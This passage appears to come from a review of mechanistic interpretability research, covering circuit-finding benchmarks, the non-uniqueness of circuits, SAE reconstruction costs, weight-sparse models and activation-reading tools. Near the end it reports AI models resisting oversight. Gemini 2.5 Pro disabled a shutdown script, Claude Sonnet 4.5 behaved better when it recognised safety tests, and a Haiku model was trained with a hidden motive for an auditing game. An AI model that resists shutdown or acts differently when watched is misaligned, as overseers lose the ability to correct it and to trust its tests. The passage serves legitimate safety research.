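EAP-IG and RelP support the same conclusion about granularity, but they don't find the same circuits. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either, so {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} have an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits overlapped by an average of 0.23 for coarse units and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's coarse circuits for two different tasks overlapped by an average of 0.56.

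The choice of method affected a coarse circuit more than the choice of task did. The Gemma models inflate this difference, because EAP-IG selects nearly all their MLP blocks for every task. But in the Llama and Qwen models, two tasks' circuits still shared 45% to 49% of their units. RelP selects more attention heads and fewer early layers than EAP-IG. So when a paper reports one circuit from one method, much of the result depends on the method.

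Circuits also depend on the examples used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing examples with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially, and cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts had this effect on circuits found with EAP-IG.

### What a benchmark can settle

A benchmark could show which method to trust. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has one competition for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables in activations. The second supplied the localisation tests on which activation regions beat SAE features. The tasks include filling in missing names, doing arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions and recalling facts about cities.

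A circuit's faithfulness depends on its size, so the circuit competition scores a method on a range of sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the method's circuit when it may use a proportion k of the model's connections, then

CPR = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD = area between f(k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

CPR (circuit performance ratio) should be high and CMD (circuit-model distance) should be close to zero. They can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. This happens when a circuit leaves out parts that normally work against the right answer, so it favours that answer more strongly than the whole model does. If faithfulness is 0.8 over half the range and 1.4 over the other half, CPR is high, at 1.1, but CMD is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

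Attribution methods and methods that train a mask over the connections did best at finding circuits. DAS, which learns a subspace from labelled examples, did best at finding causal variables. SAE features did no better than what the paper calls neurons, which are plain coordinates of an activation, as in Marks and colleagues' comparison. The result therefore shows that training an SAE gained nothing over the activation's existing axes, but not that MLP neurons match SAE features. Averaged over layers, selecting coordinates scored 1 to 4 points higher than selecting SAE features on the questions about cities, and 6 to 12 points higher on multiple-choice questions.

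Later entries have improved the scores, but none is the best overall. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several attribution methods gave the best CPR. A second approach, which discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between data samples and made other changes to how connections were chosen, gave especially good CMD. But it did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09. Arora and colleagues found that RelP had the best CMD on three tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

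The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with another, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner's 1 − CMD scores total 9.1 out of a possible 12, and MAttr's total 1.0. But MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model's performance.

For causal variables, two nonlinear extensions of DAS score 8 to 12 points higher than DAS on the city questions in Llama. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, the danger that Sutter and colleagues' theorem describes. The competition also assumes that each target variable exists. One target is the "carry the one" variable in addition, but no method exceeds 65% on it, and there is reason to doubt that Llama uses it.

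MIB doesn't measure specificity. A circuit containing most of a model's MLP blocks could be perfectly faithful on every task, and MIB would penalise it only for its size. So better scores wouldn't show that a method had isolated a behaviour.

### Whether there is one right circuit

All these comparisons assume that there is a correct circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every possibility. In a network that computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 circuits that each did so perfectly without the rest of the network. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

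Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation. Researchers wrote down two ways to build exclusive-or from simpler gates, then looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps when their values were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different matches between steps and neurons in total.

The number of circuits somewhat overstates the problem, since the search counts every working subnetwork separately, even if two differ by only one connection. The two algorithms are a more serious problem, because they describe different intermediate computations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they have to fit many tasks into the same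 weights.

Language models have the problem too, although nobody can count their circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve the missing-name task, with a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit they had already found. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With everything outside it set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time, but the two shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%.

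Chen and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that several distinct mechanisms coexist in the model and each supports the task. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though the rest of the network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept working. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the connections outside it are switched off. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal spoils the task, so the low accuracy is partly a result of the search method.

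A few neurons can be enough to change a model's answer, but they may not be the only ones that can. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions. In one, the intermediate answer is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the final answer is Scar, its villain. Yavuz gave twelve selected neurons the values they had on a question about the first step, and the model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the question, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

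In most of those cases, the model only weakly favoured one answer over the other. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. When two answers are nearly tied, many different interventions can change which one the model gives, so finding several ways to change an answer doesn't necessarily mean the model has several ways of computing it.

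### Equivalent circuits and different levels

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that it may only need to predict a model's behaviour or allow someone to control it, and several explanations can do that equally well. Their analogy is the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. The analogy is imperfect because physicists can translate one form of mechanics into the other, while nobody has shown how to translate between two algorithms that fit the same small network. Still, an engineer who wants to change one behaviour can use any explanation that predicts the result of the change.

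A stronger reply is that circuits which look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which a model that has read "A B C D" should follow a later "A B C" with "D". They extracted some circuits using prompts of common tokens and others using prompts of rare ones. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

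Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations had already shown that the rules used different components, and the tests distinguished the circuits. Much of the variation between circuits therefore seems to come from the search, which selects among connections that are individually dispensable. An easy remedy is to repeat the search and keep the connections that recur. This would not have helped with Chen and colleagues' two circuits, because their method is designed to avoid anything that recurs.

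Makou and colleagues also found that the usual way of scoring hides these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, not just the connections that the search selected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Tied scores can also inflate the measured similarity between circuits. Sheng and Fu found a high overlap between two models' ten most important attention heads, but it fell sharply once they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

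The remaining reply is that an explanation can be stable at one level even if it is unstable at a lower one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. If a single neuron seems to explain a behaviour, they should test whether the wider population can still carry out the computation without it. If a large population seems to explain the behaviour, they should test whether a few neurons would be enough. They should also look for what stays the same across conditions. The paper cites earlier studies that found the same algorithm at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, although different components carried it out.

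Their account fits the missing-name results well. Every sentence may involve a step that selects the name, even if different features carry it out each time. That step would be consistent and specific to the task, which none of Li and Subramani's circuits were on this task. But a researcher who wanted to ablate or edit the step would still have to find the right features for each sentence.

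## Sparsity, accuracy and human understanding

Researchers want explanations to use few parts, reproduce what the model does and make sense to a person, but improving one of these often makes another worse. An explanation that uses only a few features for each sentence is still hard to follow if the features change from one sentence to the next, because the reader has to know what all of them mean.

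Each aim needs its own measure. Researchers can measure sparsity by an explanation's description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. They can measure accuracy by replacing part of the model with the explanation, then estimating how much training compute an ordinary model would need to perform equally well. Understanding is the hardest to measure. The most direct test is whether a person who has read the explanation, or a language model standing in for one, can predict what happens on new text.

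### Counting the bits

L0 counts active features but ignores how many features there were to choose from. Description length includes that choice. Naming k active features in a dictionary of N takes

bits = log₂ [N! / (k! × (N − k)!)]

Naming 32 features out of 16,384 takes about 330 bits, while naming 8 out of 1,048,576 takes about 145. The larger dictionary makes each explanation less than half as long, but it has 64 times as many features. At one minute per feature, a person would need 273 hours to read the description of every feature in the smaller dictionary, and about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work, for the larger one.

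A dictionary that explains nothing can also score well if we count only the bits for each explanation. If a dictionary had a separate entry for each of a billion recorded activations, every explanation would be a single entry, which takes 30 bits to specify.

The minimum description length principle, an old idea from statistics, avoids this by adding up everything:

total = bits for the dictionary + bits for the explanations + bits for the remaining errors

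In 2024 Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed choosing among SAEs by description length instead of plain sparsity. On images of handwritten digits, features for line segments scored better by this measure than features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. Description length also gives a reason to stop splitting features at some point, which a sparsity penalty does not.

However, the best dictionary size under this principle depends on how many activations need describing. Suppose each direction has 768 entries and each entry takes 8 bits. The larger dictionary then takes 6.3 billion more bits than the smaller one but saves 185 bits per activation. If both leave the same errors, the larger one gives a shorter total description after about 34 million activations. Researchers train SAEs on billions of tokens, which is far more than enough to favour the larger dictionary. Someone trying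 to understand one worrying transcript would be better off with the smaller one.

### What reconstruction error costs

SAE papers have often reported accuracy as the share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with the activation set to zero − loss with the SAE) / (loss with the activation set to zero − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers zero a layer's activations, and is 2.1 when they use the SAE's reconstructions instead. The SAE has recovered 9.9 / 10 = 99% of the loss. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because zeroing a layer damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction would score well by comparison.

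Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, converted the damage into training compute, which made it look much worse. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit of SAE features needs SAEs at several layers, which could increase the damage.

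The conversion depends on how fast the loss falls as compute grows. If ten times more compute lowers a large model's loss by only 0.1, the SAE in the example, which raises the loss by 0.1, has the same effect as losing nine tenths of the training compute. For a weaker model whose loss would fall by 0.3 with ten times more compute, the same increase is equivalent to losing only about half of it. This is why Bushnaq considers a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

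Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's SAEs, agreed in a reply that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers. OpenAI had reported that its 16-million-feature SAE reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model with about 10% of the compute. In another reply, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind accepted the argument but pointed out that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model, and he preferred to report the plain change in loss.

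These estimates are now two years old. More recently, VPD produced a sparse version of a small four-layer model that performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. This result covers the whole network, so it can't be compared directly with the performance lost by using one SAE in a large model. But it shows that decomposing weights instead of activations can still lose a lot of performance.

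An SAE's error includes concepts that a larger SAE would capture, so it isn't just noise. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues suspect that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in a behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. If they are right, an SAE's reconstructions could set a model's performance back by most of its training compute, and the SAE could still show correctly why the model gave a particular answer. It would help much less in finding a rare behaviour that depends on the tail.

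### Making the model itself sparse

An SAE has reconstruction error because it approximates a model that was not built to be sparse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided the need for this approximation by training language models in which most weights are zero.

The OpenAI team trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at the points where parts of the network read and write. A neuron in such a model connects to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many entries.

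They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimiser searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, while every other node was held at its average value. The researchers measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

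The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the type of closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. To illustrate with invented numbers, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. If the threshold is 0.1, the model will mistake the longer nested list for a flat one.

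Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and it occurred in the complete model. Unclosed brackets in a code comment caused the opposite mistake. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way. The researchers predicted errors on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit, which is better evidence of understanding than a small number of edges.

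### What the sparse models give up

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions.

Part of this gain comes from ignoring the positions of the nonzero weights. As Gao and colleagues note, these positions also carry information, and a larger model has more possible positions. Specifying them takes about 8 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in 100 is nonzero, and about 11.4 bits if one in 1,000 is. The larger model therefore has a longer description even though it has no more connections to read.

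The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This factor is even larger than Bushnaq's estimate for inserting an SAE, though the extra compute would require more money and hardware, whereas the SAE's drawback is a less accurate explanation. Gao and colleagues have also been unable to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They hope for better training methods, but they don't expect such models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

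They propose two ways around this. Researchers could build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. Or they could train a sparse model to match an existing dense one on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, with learned maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations.

An early test of bridges gave mixed results. Changing the sparse model's "quote type" signal from double to single, and translating that change into the dense model's activations, made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote mark. A similar edit for predicting a colon at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the test used hand-picked signals.

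### Whether sparse means understandable

Gao and colleagues treat circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits to explain in detail because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

A small circuit can also be hard to find without knowing the task. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them, so a researcher might be able to trace it from the weights alone. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such edges, and parts left out of the simplified account add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

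Some evidence suggests that sparsity makes even single weights easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense Pythia-70M. It finds that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models one at a time, far more than in the dense ones.

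Nobody can spend a day on each of a million features, so researchers usually score descriptions automatically by how well a language model can use them to predict the real activations. Goodfire did this for neurons.

Automatic scores are consistent with human judgements when differences are large. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons and sparse features from a small model on a 14-point scale. As Cammarata recalls, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median sparse feature got 12, and automatic scores were also much higher for features than for neurons. In the OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year, people comparing two descriptions of a neuron tended to prefer the one with the higher automatic score, and did so more consistently when the gap between the scores was large.

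Smaller differences in interpretability may come from the scoring tool. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. With a better tool, the same neuron would have scored as easier to interpret.

A description can also score well despite being far too broad. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and a judge using its description is right 95% of the time, whether or not the feature is active. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 where the feature is active, but also flags 4,995 where it isn't, so about 98% of the flagged passages are false alarms. The description would do well in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, yet be nearly useless for monitoring. Gao's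 reply to Bushnaq proposed a stricter standard, under which a description must be necessary and sufficient for the feature to be active.

Automatic scores also don't reliably predict how useful a feature is. Even features from a GPT-2 with random weights can score well, and in Anthropic's steering test, the texts that activate a feature hardly helped Claude predict its effect. To use a feature, a researcher needs to know its effect as well as when it is active.

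### Describing an activation in words

An alternative is to describe the whole activation in ordinary language without first splitting it into features. The reader then has no new dictionary to learn. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method of this kind, which uses three copies of a language model:

1. The target is the original model, which supplies the activations.
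2. The verbalizer takes one activation and writes a passage of text about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to recreate the activation.

The researchers train the verbalizer and reconstructor together with reinforcement learning, scoring the text by how closely the recreated activation matches the original. The design resembles an SAE, with a passage of English in place of the sparse code.

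Some of the results agree with those from other methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, "rabbit" appeared in the text as the planned rhyme before the model wrote it. Attribution graphs had shown similar planning in an earlier Claude model. The method also helped Anthropic find the training data that had caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

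The most informative test is an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor had to work out the motive without seeing the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper, describes this as an automated benchmark in which AI agents do the auditing. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model had been deliberately trained to have a hidden motive.

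The verbalizer's explanations can contain false statements. One included the false claim that the prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers can check such a claim against the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them with other methods.

The training objective probably explains part of the problem, because it rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true. An invented detail doesn't lower the reward if the reconstructor ignores it, and may even raise it if the two models have learned to use the detail as a signal for something else.

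A related doubt affects Anthropic's finding that Claude often suspects it is being tested without saying so. The explanations showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The verbalizer therefore doesn't mention tests all the time. But it is itself a capable language model, and it might infer from the large amount of prompt information in an activation that the prompt looks like a test, even if the target model had not. To check whether the target model had, researchers would need to change the supposed suspicion inside it and see whether its behaviour changed.

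The method also takes a lot of compute. It requires training two copies of a language model and then generating hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens takes much less compute to run because it consists of one matrix per layer. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions. Multiplying an activation by the average shows which words the activation tends to promote later in the model.

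A few positions can have huge, erratic gradients that distort the average. If one entry of the table is 0.4 at one position, 0.5 at another and 30 at a third, the average is 10.3, which is far from all three. The improved J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, sorts each layer's activations into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines these Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also calculates gradients with less noise and filters out spurious words.

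Anthropic's tests showed that the J++ lens is more reliable than earlier lenses, but they didn't show how often its readings are right. The lens also returns a list of words, which suits a concept like "Texas" better than a thought like "the user may be lying about this".

Both methods may miss anything the model does not represent in a form close to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduced the lens, concludes that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. An accurate, readable account of that small set could still leave out most of the computation.

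### Why two teams changed their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained that it had abandoned complete reverse-engineering, in large part because of problems with measurement. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in SAEs. In retrospect, they did not know what a lower but nonzero reconstruction error meant, or how low it had to be for any particular purpose. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the team had learned little in the first half of that year. They learned more once they tried to use SAEs for something. They now want to judge all interpretability work, including reverse-engineering, by its results on practical tasks.

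Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time in safety tests because it often recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about real use, then subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs, which had taken years of work to develop, did no better than this single vector.

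The DeepMind team didn't always need the model's activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. After that, Gemini always allowed the shutdown.

Lindsey's December 2026 account of Anthropic's new priorities gives a reason to doubt that reading a model's written reasoning will keep working. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly and investigations into why models have attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. The two teams disagree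 somewhat about how far to trust written reasoning, but neither thinks useful work has to wait for a full decomposition.

### The case for full decomposition

The best argument for continuing is that a partial explanation cannot show that something is absent. A steering vector can reveal that a model behaves worse when it does not expect a test, but it can't rule out a second mechanism that nobody has thought to look for. A complete and readable decomposition could in principle. Nanda considers this too narrow a goal for the field, and an SAE is far from achieving it if its reconstructions make the model perform like one trained with less than half the compute.

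Supporters also expect the work to become easier. Cammarata reports legible neurons even in models with up to trillions of parameters, which would spare researchers from having to build substitutes. AI agents could then run the enormous number of experiments that a full account would need. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to choosing research by its expected usefulness at all, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that reverse-engineering may yet succeed and that some researchers should pursue it, but they object to making it the field's main focus.

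Even with a perfect set of features, the connections between them could be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that because features overlap in the residual stream, the weights can connect two features that are never active on the same text. Someone reading the weights like a computer program would see an instruction that the model never carries out.

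Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Removing them could leave a sparse network that a person can understand, with no need to train one from scratch. In an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the researchers had trained the model to learn. They are now studying these weights in a trained language model with only one layer.
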